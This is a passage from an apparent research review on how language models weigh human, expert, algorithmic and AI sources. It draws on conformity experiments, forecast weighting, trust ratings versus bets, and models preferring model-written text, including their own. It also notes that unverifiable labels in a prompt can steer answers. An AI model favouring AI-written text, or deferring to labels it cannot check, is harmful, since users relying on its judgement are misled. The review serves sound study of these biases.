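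Part of the problem is that a lone dissenter of any kind has little effect on these models. In Asch's experiments, people went along with a wrong group in about 32% of trials, and one dissenter reduced this to about 5.5%. In the models, conformity was 14.1% with one correct peer among seven unlabelled ones, compared with 13.3% without one. The models therefore largely ignored the correct human for reasons unrelated to the source being human.

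The fairest comparison in this variant is between the two mixed cases. The seven answers are the same in both and only the tags are reversed, so the size of the majority can't explain a difference between them. The models followed the majority in 20.0% of trials when six AI assistants opposed one human, and in 10.2% when six humans opposed one AI assistant.

An experiment with a six-to-one majority doesn't show what a model would do when one human disagrees with one AI. The majority is itself evidence for the wrong answer, and the tags may matter more or less when the numbers are equal. Bajaj and Tiganj's conflict experiment has equal numbers, but it describes the AI only as "an LLM" and doesn't present it as similar to the model.

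### Safety labels

Soffer and colleagues also replaced the group tags with claims about safety, labelling each peer either a "safety-aligned system" or an "unaligned system". In most versions of the prompt, they explained that an aligned system had been trained and evaluated against human safety guidelines. All the peers in this test were AI systems, so it doesn't compare AI with humans, but it shows how much a different kind of label can change an AI source's influence.

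When the prompt did not mention the model's own status, the models followed a group that gave a wrong answer in 19.2% of trials if the group was labelled as aligned systems, and in 4.4% if it was labelled as unaligned systems. This gap of about 15 points is more than twice the gap between AI assistants and humans. The label describes conduct rather than knowledge, so it has no obvious bearing on whether a system can recognise a hypothesis. It might still be reasonable to trust an unaligned system less, since it could give wrong answers on purpose.

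The researchers then changed the prompt's description of the model while leaving the peers' tags alone:

| The prompt's description of the model | Follows wrong aligned systems | Follows wrong unaligned systems |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-aligned | 23.0% | 2.0% |
| Not mentioned | 19.2% | 4.4% |
| Unaligned | 14.9% | 11.6% |

The peers in each column have the same label, so they appear equally reliable. But the models followed them more when the prompt put the model in the same group as the peers. Models were about six times as likely to follow unaligned peers when told that they themselves were unaligned as when told that they were aligned. A model's similarity to a source can therefore affect how much it defers, separately from what the label suggests about the source.

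A second pair of labels, "safety-audited" and "unaudited", gave more mixed results. When the prompt described the model as unaudited rather than audited, its conformity to unaudited peers rose from 3.9% to 12.0%, but its conformity to audited peers barely changed, from 24.1% to 22.9%.

The comparison between AI and humans lacks this kind of control. In that test, the researchers always told the models their true identity because they didn't want the models to play a role. The 5.6-point gap may therefore combine a preference for similar sources with a belief that AI assistants are more reliable.

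The safety labels did not help the models use a correct answer from a distrusted source. When six systems labelled aligned were wrong and one labelled unaligned was right, conformity to the wrong answer rose from 19.2% to 29.6%, and to 35.9% if the prompt also called the model itself aligned. A sentence in a prompt can produce these effects, and the model cannot check it, so anyone who can write the labels can influence the answer.

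These rates all come from models that answered with only a letter. When the models reasoned in writing first, the gap between AI and human groups mostly disappeared.

### GPT-4's weighting of human forecasts

In 2025, Feng and colleagues measured a much smaller preference using numerical forecasts. They report the weight on advice on a 100-point scale, so the human's 0.25 in the earlier example would be 25.

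They took the forecasts from an existing dataset and gave GPT-4 four kinds of pairs: two humans, two algorithms, one of each, or two sources with no stated identity. Each kind of pair ran for 200 rounds in each order. When both advisers had similarly large errors, a regression gave this estimate:

weight = 61.2 − 1.5 × human − 0.2 × algorithm − 0.287 × error in the previous round

Here "human" is 1 if the prompt called the source human and 0 otherwise, and "algorithm" works the same way. A source labelled human therefore received about 1.5 points less than an unidentified source with the same previous error. A source would lose about the same amount if its previous error were five units larger.

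The unidentified sources were paired only with each other, and the two weights in a pair always add up to 100, so their average weight is 50 whatever GPT-4 does. That average is a neutral reference point and does not show how GPT-4 would weigh an anonymous adviser against a human one. The weights for the human and the algorithm differ by about 1.3 points, and Feng and colleagues report no separate test of that difference.

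The estimate of the human penalty is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 3.0 points. The penalty was similar, at 1.2 points, when both advisers had small errors, and reached 2.5 points when their errors differed and the less accurate adviser came second. Its direction is consistent, but the human label makes very little difference in any one forecast, since individual weights typically differ from the regression's prediction by about 20 points.

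Feng and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4 punishes human errors more than algorithmic ones. Their regression does not support this. When they let the effect of an error differ by source, the estimates were:

weight on a human = 59.7 − 0.289 × error

weight on an algorithm = 61.5 − 0.301 × error

The algorithm starts 1.8 points higher than the human but loses slightly more for each additional unit of error. The slopes differ by 0.012, well within the uncertainty of the estimates, so GPT-4 seems to react to human and algorithmic errors in the same way.

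The claim probably comes from comparing each source with the unidentified ones. GPT-4 gave a human less weight than an unidentified source once the error passed about 16 units, but an algorithm only once it passed about 37, because the algorithm started with a higher weight. GPT-4 gave the human slightly less weight than the algorithm throughout, which is a different bias from losing trust in the human faster after a mistake.

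The algorithm here is a machine-learning predictor, so the result is weak evidence about whether GPT-4 favours other language models. Statistical predictors often beat human judgment at forecasting, and a model could have learned this from its training data. In Bo and colleagues' study, models likewise bet more often on an algorithm than on a human expert with the same overall accuracy.

Feng and colleagues recommend calling the human an expert to reduce the bias, but they report no test of this. The humans in Bo and colleagues' bets were already experts, which suggests that the label may not be enough when the human is compared with an algorithm on a forecasting task.

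### Model-written text without a label

The evidence so far concerns what a prompt says about a source. A model might also favour AI sources without being told which ones they are, if it responds well to how language models write. This would matter in practice because answers usually come with an explanation, and documents often don't say who or what wrote them.

In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models factual questions, each with two passages of about the same length, one from Wikipedia and one that the model itself had generated earlier. They kept only questions where the passages led the model to different answers and exactly one answer was right. They randomised the order of the passages, so a preference for whichever came first could not explain the results.

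The models answered 71–95% of the questions correctly when only their own generated passage was right. When only the Wikipedia passage was right, they answered 15–22% correctly, even though each model had answered all of those questions correctly when given the Wikipedia passage alone.

Agreement with the model's memory can't be the main reason it favours generated passages. Tan and colleagues tested this by selecting questions on which the model's answer from memory differed from the answers in both the generated passage and the Wikipedia passage. In one dataset, GPT-3.5 still followed the wrong passage it had generated on 68% of these questions and the correct Wikipedia passage on 13%.

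Two features of the text explain more of the preference for generated passages. First, these passages tended to repeat the wording of the question, and the preference was stronger when they repeated much more of it than the Wikipedia passage did. Second, they were complete, while the retrieval system had cut the Wikipedia articles into blocks of about 100 words that could begin or end in the middle of a point.

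When the researchers cut off generated passages in a similar way, GPT-3.5 followed the generated passage in 74% of the cases where it followed either passage, down from 88%. For the larger Llama 2 model, the share fell from 80% to 61%. The preference for generated passages might therefore be much smaller if the human passages were well written and answered the question directly.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that models preferred model-written text when choosing between goods. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write alternatives. The same models then chose between two descriptions of the same item, in both orders and without being told who wrote them. In the product prompt published in an earlier version of the paper (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), they asked for a recommendation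 and required a choice even if the products were practically identical.

A small group of people made the same choices for text by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The percentages show how often each group chose the item with the model-written description:

| Item | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
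| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

Laurito and colleagues compared the models' choices with people's to separate bias from quality. If GPT-4 wrote better descriptions, people should have chosen them about as often as the models did. People chose its product descriptions less often, and Laurito and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which the style of a text leads a model to rate the thing it describes more highly.

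People also preferred GPT-4's text for papers and films, so some of the models' preference there may reflect quality. The human comparison is weak because it relies on 13 research assistants, only six for each kind of item. The film summaries may also have differed in content, since the models wrote them from just a title and a year.

Models may prefer model-written text even when another model wrote it. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the choices to separate the general appeal of each writer's text, each chooser's preference for model-written text, and any extra preference for text by the same model. For products, the models chose their own text over the human's 78.8% of the time and other models' text over the human's 77.5% of the time.

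Across all three item types, the extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test would almost certainly have detected a preference of five points. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, so they seem to share a preference for its style.

Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this interest, but the reanalysis uses the original study's public data. In the runs that recorded order, the order of the descriptions decided the choice for a median of 40% of items. Because the models saw each pair in both orders, this effect pulls the percentages towards 50% and may hide some of the preference for model-written text.

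Other studies have found that models favour their own text. The models Tan and colleagues tested usually relied more on their own passages than on another model's. TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds* describes research by Jiannan Xu at the University of Maryland in which models screening job applicants favoured résumés they had written over those written by humans or competing systems.

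The evidence on models as judges is less consistent. Żatuchin cites a test in which 20 models judged pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own answer and nine favoured the other. He also cites a retrieval study that found self-preference when the prompt concerned style, but not when it concerned facts. A preference for AI prose may therefore affect factual answers less than it affects recommendations, although Tan and colleagues' results show that the form of a passage can still decide a factual answer.

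A text and its label can also have opposite effects on a model's preference. With Queneau's stories, correct labels turned the models' slight preference for the AI versions into a preference for the human ones. The sources in the tests by Soffer and colleagues and by Bajaj and Tiganj give bare answers, so neither experiment measures how an AI adviser's writing might add to its influence or offset the effect of its label.

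## The case that the preference depends on how the model is asked

The experiments on human experts used different models from those on AI peers, so their results could conflict simply because the models differ. Bo and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same eight models for both ratings and bets. Most favoured the human in their ratings and the algorithm in their bets.

Both kinds of question come up in practice. A manager might ask a chatbot whether to replace employees with an automated tool and then act on the opinion it states. A medical system reveals a preference without stating one when it has to choose between a doctor's diagnosis and an algorithm's.

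The mid-2024 tests used four pairs of models, each with a smaller and a larger one: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet. The rerun on newer models in January 2026 gave quite different results.

### Ratings of trust

In the ratings, the human is always a specialist, such as a pilot for flying a plane or a radio DJ for recommending music. The alternative is described only as "an algorithm", and the prompt includes no information about how well either performs. In the published example, the model rates a journalist 75 out of 100 and an algorithm 70 for writing a news article. For recommending a marketing strategy, it rates a marketer 70 and an algorithm 80.

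Each model rated each of the 27 tasks 100 times, with the tasks and advisers in random order. Subtracting the algorithm's rating from the human's gives a trust gap, which is positive when the model trusts the human more. These are the average gaps that Bo and colleagues found:

| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (3.5 Turbo, 4 Turbo) | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | 30.7 | 26.7 |
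| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 28.0 | 20.0 |
| Claude 3 (Haiku, Sonnet) | 17.4 | 5.1 |

The text of the paper assigns the largest gap to the larger Llama 3 model, but the averages it reports, 21.2 for the smaller models and 15.7 for the larger ones, are consistent only with that gap belonging to the smaller Llama 3 model. The GPT pair is an exception to the trend of smaller gaps in larger models.

Five of the eight models rated the human significantly higher than the algorithm on every task. The tasks come from a survey by Castelo and colleagues, in which people trusted the human more on 77% of them. The gap between a model's two ratings tended to be larger on the tasks where people's gap was larger, and the larger models followed the human pattern more closely. This is what one would expect if the ratings reflected opinions about algorithms in the models' training text.

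The survey differed from the test in that each person rated only one of the two advisers, while the models rated both in the same reply. *AI aversion or appreciation?* reports that, in studies of people, a preference for AI is stronger when different people judge the AI and the human than when the same people judge both. If models respond similarly, rating both advisers together may have widened the gap in favour of humans.

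### Bets on a track record

In the heart disease version of the bets, the user says they have built an algorithm to predict whether patients at a local hospital have cardiovascular disease, and have asked a cardiologist to make the same predictions. The user lists both predictions and the true outcome for ten patients. The user then offers the model $100 to bet on whichever adviser will get a final prediction right, and warns that it will lose $100 if it doesn't bet.

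In the published example, the algorithm and the cardiologist agree about five of the ten patients, and both are right about all five. They disagree about the other five, where the algorithm is right four times and the cardiologist once, for totals of nine and six. The model correctly bets on the algorithm.

By design, the better adviser was 90% accurate and the worse one 50%. The cardiologist was right six times out of ten, which suggests that the researchers drew the predictions at random rather than fixing how many each adviser got right. If so, the worse adviser would equal or beat the better one in about 3% of prompts, which is too rare to affect the results much.

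Each model made 200 bets on each of six tasks, which covered heart disease, airport traffic, students' performance, reoffending, romantic matches and film ratings. The human was the better adviser in half of the trials, so a perfect bettor would have backed each side half of the time.

The models chose the algorithm more often than they chose the human on every task. The algorithm received about 70% of the bets in the student and reoffending tasks, so at least about a fifth of those bets went to an algorithm that had performed worse than the human. The preference was weakest on heart disease, where the models chose the algorithm in 52.8% of replies, the cardiologist in 34.6% and neither in the rest.

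Five models significantly favoured the algorithm on all six tasks: GPT-3.5 Turbo, both Llama 3 models and both Claude 3 models. The most extreme results came from the reoffending task, where Llama 3 8B chose the algorithm every time. Claude 3 Haiku was 66 times as likely to pick the better adviser when that adviser was the algorithm, so it chose the probation officer in fewer than 2% of the trials where the officer was more accurate. Llama 3.1 70B also leaned towards the algorithm, but not significantly on every task. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B showed no consistent lean, and Llama 3.1 8B seemed to choose at random. Of these last three models' 18 results across the six tasks, five significantly favoured the algorithm, three favoured the human and ten favoured neither.

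When GPT-4 Turbo picked an adviser, it usually picked the better one. But it expressed no preference in about three-quarters of its 1,200 trials, and it produced 94% of all such replies. Bo and colleagues excluded these replies from their analyses, so the result for GPT-4 Turbo comes from only about 300 trials.

A regression on the bets separates the effect of the label from the effect of model size:

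log-odds of picking the better adviser = −0.78 + 2.04 × algorithm + 1.52 × larger + 0.58 × algorithm × larger

Here "algorithm" is 1 if the better adviser is the algorithm and 0 if it is the human, and "larger" is 1 for the larger model in a pair. On a typical task where the human is the better adviser, a smaller model's log-odds of betting correctly are −0.78, a probability of about 31%, which is worse than chance. If the better adviser is the algorithm, the log-odds rise to 1.26 and the probability to about 78%. A larger model bets correctly with a probability of 68% when the human is better and 97% when the algorithm is.

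Bo and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. This is true in probabilities, where the gap between the two cases shrinks from almost 50 points to about 30. But on the log-odds scale, having the algorithm as the better adviser adds 2.04 for a smaller model and 2.62 for a larger one. Larger models were clearly better at identifying the better adviser, though it is less clear that the label affected them less.

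In most trials, smaller models bet against a human who had made nine correct predictions out of ten, when the algorithm had made only five. A bettor who started with no idea how accurate either adviser was should conclude from those records that the human has about a 97% chance of being the more accurate. Some lean towards algorithms can be defended, because they often beat experts at forecasting and ten rows are limited evidence. But only a very strong prior belief in algorithms would justify betting against a human with that record.

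To check that the preference came from the labels, Bo and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with two algorithms and no human. In the reoffending task, they named the advisers "Algorithm A" and "Algorithm B", and the models backed A exactly half the time. In the student performance task, they used random strings as names. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured one of the strings, which the researchers attributed to chance, and the other models split 52% to 48%. The prompt's layout therefore doesn't seem to produce a preference by itself.

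These controls leave open another possible cause. The user in the cardiologist prompt says "We've built an algorithm", so the algorithm is the user's own work and the cardiologist is an outsider. A model that tends to please users might back the algorithm for that reason. Comparing two algorithms can't rule this out, because neither is a human outsider.

### The January 2026 rerun

Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. The same regression, fitted to the new bets, gives these probabilities of picking the better adviser on a typical task:

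| Model size | Better adviser | Mid-2024 models | January 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Human | 31% | 93% |
| Smaller | Algorithm | 78% | 98% |
| Larger | Human | 68% | 96% |
| Larger | Algorithm | 97% | over 99% |

The main change is that the intercept rose from −0.78 to 2.65. The newer models are much better at working out from ten rows who has done well, and they have lost most of the harmful bias against humans who performed better.

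It is harder to tell whether the underlying preference for the algorithm has also gone. The coefficient for the algorithm fell from 2.04 to 1.46 and is just short of significance (p = 0.06). A smaller model still bets wrongly about 7% of the time when the human is better and 2% when the algorithm is. When one adviser is right 90% of the time and the other 50%, models that can tally their records make few mistakes, so any effect of the label would be hard to see. Two advisers with similar records would test this better.

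The ratings changed more than the bets did. The average trust gap was close to zero, and only GPT-5's gap differed significantly from zero, in the algorithm's favour (p = 0.04). Yet all six models gave the algorithm the higher of the two ratings more often than chance would predict.

Both results can be true if the human wins less often but by larger margins. Suppose a model rates the algorithm 5 points higher on 18 tasks and the human 10 points higher on the other nine. The average gap is zero, but the algorithm wins two-thirds of the comparisons, so the model prefers algorithms only if one counts wins rather than averaging points. The newer models still tended to favour humans on subjective and interpretive tasks, which fits this pattern.

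Bo and colleagues also report that the mismatch between ratings and bets has reversed. In 2024, all eight models put the human first more often in the ratings than in the bets. In 2026, all six put the human first less often in the ratings than in the bets, and the difference was clear for four of them. The reversal mostly shows that the ratings now favour the algorithm, and it is weak evidence about the models' preferences in the bets. A model that nearly always backs the better adviser will back the human in close to half of the trials, whatever its preference, because the human is better in half of them.

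The researchers don't know what caused the change. They suggest that the newer models reason better and that these models' training data may contain more favourable views of AI. A result from mid-2024 did not reliably predict how models behaved about 18 months later.

### Whether a model has a general preference at all

If the argument from these experiments is taken to its conclusion, no single number describes a model's preference between humans and AI. A model's reply depends on the whole prompt, including the question, the evidence and the permitted answers. An experiment that changes only the source label measures the label's effect in that prompt, and the effect could be larger, smaller or reversed in a different one. If this is right, studies that find deference to experts don't contradict studies that find deference to AI, and it is a mistake to ask which found the true preference.

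The 2024 results support this view. On the six tasks the experiments shared, the typical model put the human first 2.6 times as often in its ratings as in its bets. The ratio ranged from 1.3 for Claude 3 Sonnet to 8.5 for Claude 3 Haiku. Six of the eight models favoured the human in one experiment and the algorithm in the other. Claude 3 Sonnet favoured the algorithm in both, and Llama 3.1 8B favoured the human in both.

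Ratings can also change direction without a switch to bets. In *Do large language model outputs exhibit algorithm aversion?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 rate human experts and algorithmic tools on six decision-making tasks. Its stated trust in the tools was lower when the decision had a human-centred aim and higher when the aim was machine-centred. People in the same research showed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the result shows that changing a decision's purpose in the prompt can alter stated trust even when the advisers stay the same.

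In research on other kinds of preference, even the size of the mismatch between stated and revealed preferences varies. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models. They ranked the values once from abstract comparisons and once from choices in moral dilemmas, then measured how well the two rankings agreed on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

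When both tests forced a choice, Llama 3.1 405B scored about 0.2. Its score rose to about 0.7 when the abstract comparisons also allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends", because weak preferences dropped out of the ranking. When the dilemmas allowed those answers too, many models' scores fell to about zero or below. This drop is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it appears, because some models chose so rarely that there was little to rank. Still, the same model can look consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers researchers allow. Bo and colleagues allowed ties in the ratings but told the models that they had to bet.

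Gu, Wang and Han (2025) claim more broadly in *Alignment Revisited* that minor changes to a prompt often reverse the choices of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their examples are less convincing. In one, they first ask whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then whether a car should swerve to save five pedestrians if it will hit one person, or two. A model with a stable preference could reasonably change its answer when the number of deaths changes.

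People's preferences between humans and AI also depend on how they are measured. According to *AI aversion or appreciation?*, people favour AI more in their attitudes than in their behaviour. The 2024 models showed the opposite pattern, favouring humans in their ratings but algorithms in their bets. *Not all AI is created equal* argues that consumers' resistance to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

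### What else differed between ratings and bets

The two experiments behind the 2024 results differ in more than the form of the question, which weakens their use as evidence here. The rating prompts gave no information about performance, while the betting prompts included ten past predictions from each adviser. A model can consistently trust cardiologists in general and still bet on an algorithm with a better record. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts are hard to compare directly. They chose to stay close to the original studies of people rather than design matching prompts.

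Separating the two explanations would require testing both ratings and bets, each with and without a track record. Bo and colleagues tested only ratings without a record and bets with one. Some people in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues bet without seeing any past forecasts, but Bo and colleagues had no equivalent condition for the language models. Without that control, nobody can tell whether the record made the models more willing to back the algorithm or whether they would have backed it anyway.

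Other experiments partly fill the two gaps. Feng and colleagues report a mismatch between GPT-4's trust scores and the weight it gave to advice when the prompt included both advisers' previous errors. In one experiment, labelling an adviser as human significantly lowered the weight but not the trust score.

The estimates are close, though. When both advisers had large errors, the human received 1.3 points less weight than the algorithm and a trust score 1.1 points lower. When both had small errors, the differences were 1.1 and 0.9 points. Only one effect reached significance, but that doesn't show that the two differ. Given the same evidence, GPT-4 leaned slightly towards the algorithm on both measures.

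The closest test of reliance without a track record is Bajaj and Tiganj's conflict experiment, in which models sided with the expert in most cases where they switched answers. Together, these results suggest that the evidence in the prompt may matter more than the form of the question. Models favoured the expert when the prompt gave no track records and leaned towards the algorithm when it did, both in what they said and in whose answer they adopted. The comparison is rough because it mixes models and tasks, and because the humans whose forecasts GPT-4 weighed were not described as experts.

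Track records can't be the whole explanation either, because humans and algorithms had equally good records across all the betting trials. Balanced evidence should remove a prior preference for humans, but it gives no reason to prefer algorithms. Something else in the betting prompts must have favoured the algorithm in 2024. It may have been the mention that the user had built it, or the fact that the tasks suited statistical prediction. Bo and colleagues chose the tasks partly because there are real datasets that someone could plausibly use to train an algorithm.

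Few studies so far have directly compared what models say about sources with what they do. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that the two usually, but not always, agree in direction for open-weight models. That makes the sharp reversal in the 2024 bets look less like a general rule about language models.

The reversal is also weak evidence about deference to other language models. The adviser in the cardiologist prompt is an algorithm built to predict heart disease, and a model could rely on such a tool without relying on a chatbot's opinion about the same patient. Bo and colleagues used the words "LLM agent" only in the ratings, so their experiments can't show whether a model that bets on an algorithm over a cardiologist would also bet on another language model.

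## Whether models follow humans as such or the source that seems more reliable

When a model sides with "a domain expert" against "an LLM", it may be giving extra weight to people, or to whichever source sounds more likely to be right. Comparing prompts that differ in who counts as an expert helps to separate these explanations:

| Labels | Who is the expert | Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
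| Domain expert, LLM | The human | Bajaj and Tiganj | Direct conflict | 81–95% of switches went to the expert |
| Friend, LLM | Neither | Bajaj and Tiganj | Direct conflict | 28–40% of switches went to the friend |
| Human participant, AI assistant | Neither | Soffer and colleagues | Groups of seven, mostly in separate prompts | Models adopted a wrong AI group's answer in 17.4% of trials and a wrong human group's in 11.8% |
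| Human expert, "LLM agent" | The human | Bo and colleagues | Trust ratings | Human rated higher, by more than over a plain algorithm |
| Human expert, "expert algorithm" | Both | Bo and colleagues | Trust ratings | Human rated higher, by less than over a plain algorithm |

When the human source is a friend instead of an expert, most of the models' switches are to the LLM's answer. A preference for people as such should also favor the friend, so if these models have one, it is too weak to make up for the friend's lack of expertise.

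The third row fits this pattern because the human participants also had no stated expertise. This resolves much of the apparent contradiction between the two teams.

### Changing the expertise and keeping the human

The last two rows come from a check that Bo and colleagues ran on their 2024 trust ratings. They repeated all 27 tasks with "LLM agent" in place of "algorithm", and then with an algorithm whose name matched the human expert's role. For driving a car, for example, they compared a human driver with an autonomous driving algorithm. The gap in trust ratings widened with the LLM agent and narrowed with the specialised algorithm, but every model still rated the human significantly higher in both versions.

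The lead that remains in the last row is the table's best evidence for a preference for humans as such, but it is not strong evidence, because sources with matching names may not be equally reliable. In 2024, a model could reasonably have believed that drivers were better than driving software, or that a comedian was a better judge of jokes than any algorithm. Also, by January 2026, newer models no longer preferred humans over a plain algorithm on average, and Bo and colleagues report no rerun with the other two labels.

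Naming a different author can also change how a model rates a text without changing whether it corrects errors. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, showed models the same text and told them either that they had written it or that another model had. Averaged over 40 model versions, ratings were 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the model was told it was the author. But in a matched test on wrong answers, all 34 versions corrected every one, whichever author the prompt named. Because every version scored perfectly, the test could not show an effect of the named author, and harder errors might have revealed one.

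Other experiments vary expertise while keeping the source human. In *ROUNDS* (2026), seven models worked through a clinical case over several turns and then received a wrong diagnosis, credited to either a clinician or a layperson. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the models' average final accuracy was 29.8% after the clinician's diagnosis and 51.5% after the layperson's. On a second set, MedMCQA, the figures were 45.7% and 68.3%. Every model was less accurate after the clinician's diagnosis on every dataset.

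On MedQA, the four models with extra medical training were 20.2 to 37.7 points less accurate with the clinician than with the layperson. The gap was 4.5 to 14.5 points for the three general-purpose models. One possible reason is that training on medical texts makes a model more likely to accept what clinicians say, as well as adding to its medical knowledge.

Expertise also matters when the source is an AI. In Tang and Lin's study, a specialist assistant changed more answers than one with no stated expertise, even when both gave the same argument. Soffer and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave AI peers safety labels.

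Some evidence points the other way. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, cite an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which models acting as judges trusted the same content more when it was labeled as human-written. But like the experiments with Queneau's stories, this one concerns judgments about texts rather than a model's own answers to questions.

No published experiment seems to have tested a human expert against an AI that the prompt also describes as an expert. This is the most important missing comparison, because it would keep expertise equal and change only whether the source is human. A comparison between an ordinary person and a specialist AI is also missing. If models follow the source that seems more reliable, they should side with the specialist AI over the ordinary person more often than they side with a plain LLM over a friend.

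### Experts, students and AI assistants with the same wrong answer

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) reports a newer experiment that attributes the same wrong answers to experts, novices and AI systems in separate prompts. Four models each answered 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages, first without a hint and then with an added sentence such as "A subject expert chose option C." All the misleading sentences for a given question named the same wrong option, so one source could not have had more influence because its option was more tempting.

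In some versions, the sentence described the source only by its accuracy, as "a source that is correct 90% of the time", for example. The first column of figures below gives each model's accuracy without a source. The others count only questions that the model had answered correctly alone, and give the percentage on which it then moved to the source's wrong option:

| Model | Accuracy alone | AI assistant | Student | Expert | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 50% | Source right 90% |
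|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.0 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 37.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.4 | 11.1 | 14.5 | 66.0 | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.0 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 17.0 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.2 | 18.1 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

The expert had the most influence on every model, and the fact that the expert is human does not explain this. When the sentence instead said that most people had chosen the wrong option, it changed 12.5% of correct answers across the four models, compared with 41.1% for the expert, although both versions describe humans.

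The results for the student are harder to explain by reliability. The sentence described the student as having "guessed", which sounds less reliable than an AI assistant that "chose" an option. Yet every model followed the student at least as often as it followed the AI assistant. The difference is large for Qwen and close to zero for GPT-5.4. This result also conflicts with Bajaj and Tiganj's finding that models follow an LLM more than a friend.

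Ravikiran and Vohra warn against ranking the weaker sources. They used only one wording for each and did not report how often an irrelevant sentence would have moved a model to the same wrong option, so some of the smaller percentages may be noise. Still, the student's influence is consistent with a modest preference for humans as such, at least in Qwen.

The last three columns test the reliability explanation more directly, because the prompt states the source's accuracy and does not say whether the source is human. Gemma followed a source with 90% accuracy far more often than one with 20%, and Claude did the same to a lesser extent. The stated accuracy barely affected GPT-5.4 and did not affect Qwen. All four models followed "a subject expert" more often than the source with 90% accuracy, though only Claude's margin is clear.

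So the word "expert" may influence models beyond the accuracy it suggests. A model could have learned that people usually accept an expert's answer without learning to estimate how often such an expert is right. The models answered with only a letter, which gave them little chance to reason before answering.

### Whether preferring experts is a mistake

Bajaj and Tiganj never told the models that the expert was right only half the time, so following the expert was not necessarily a mistake. To show that a model reasons badly, researchers would have to give it evidence about the source's accuracy and find that it misuses that evidence.

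How reliable an expert must be to deserve deference depends on the other evidence. Suppose that a model is right 90% of the time on yes/no questions and that an LLM right 70% of the time agrees with it. A human expert, who is right a share *e* of the time, contradicts them both. If all three make their mistakes independently, the odds in favour of the model's answer are

(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.7 ÷ 0.3) × ((1 − e) ÷ e) = 21 × (1 − e) ÷ e

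The model should yield when these odds fall below 1, which happens when the expert's accuracy, e, is above 21 ÷ 22, or about 95%. Without the LLM, the threshold would be 90%.

Even with an average of 90%, the model is much less sure of its answers to some questions. If it thinks its answer is 60% likely to be right, the LLM's support raises the odds to only 3.5 to 1, and the model should defer to a contradicting expert who is right more than 78% of the time. A sensible model would therefore keep most of its answers and give up the doubtful ones. On BoolQ, the models yielded to a contradicting expert in 13% of trials, which is not obviously too often.

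Ravikiran and Vohra's results give a rough idea of when following experts pays off. Across their four models, accuracy was 49.9% with an irrelevant sentence, 84.9% when an expert named the right option and 30.0% when an expert named a wrong one. If r is the share of questions on which the expert is right, the models' accuracy with an expert is

r × 84.9 + (1 − r) × 30.0

This is more than 49.9% if the expert is right at least 37% of the time. An expert who was right only half the time would have raised the models' accuracy to about 57%. Being right half the time is much better than chance on a question with many options, and the models were wrong about half the time on their own. The deference that looks harmful in the table would therefore have helped with almost any real expert.

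Ravikiran and Vohra likewise say that their results do not show that deference is irrational. The prompts that included a source's accuracy come closer to revealing mistakes. When a single source contradicts a model and their errors are independent, the model should defer if the source is right more often than the model. GPT-5.4 was right on 46% of the questions, so a source with a stated accuracy of 90% should usually have persuaded it, but it changed only 9.6% of its correct answers. Qwen made the opposite mistake, giving up 27.3% of its correct answers for a source with a stated accuracy of 20%.

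GPT-5.4's behavior is partly defensible. The test counts only questions that the model answered correctly on its own, and its confidence was probably higher on those than on the rest. Discounting an accuracy figure given without evidence may also have been reasonable. Qwen's behavior is harder to defend, because doubting the 20% figure is a poor reason to follow the source.

### When models make the same mistakes

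The calculation with the 70% LLM treats the LLM's agreement as independent evidence. If the LLM tends to make the same mistakes as the model, its agreement is weaker evidence, because it would often agree even when the model is wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this overlap in 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Two models judged the same claims separately, and the researchers counted how often both accepted a false one. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

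both wrong = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)) × √(p₂ × (1 − p₂))

With independent errors, ρ is zero and only the first term remains. For the models' written answers, the average correlation was 0.25.

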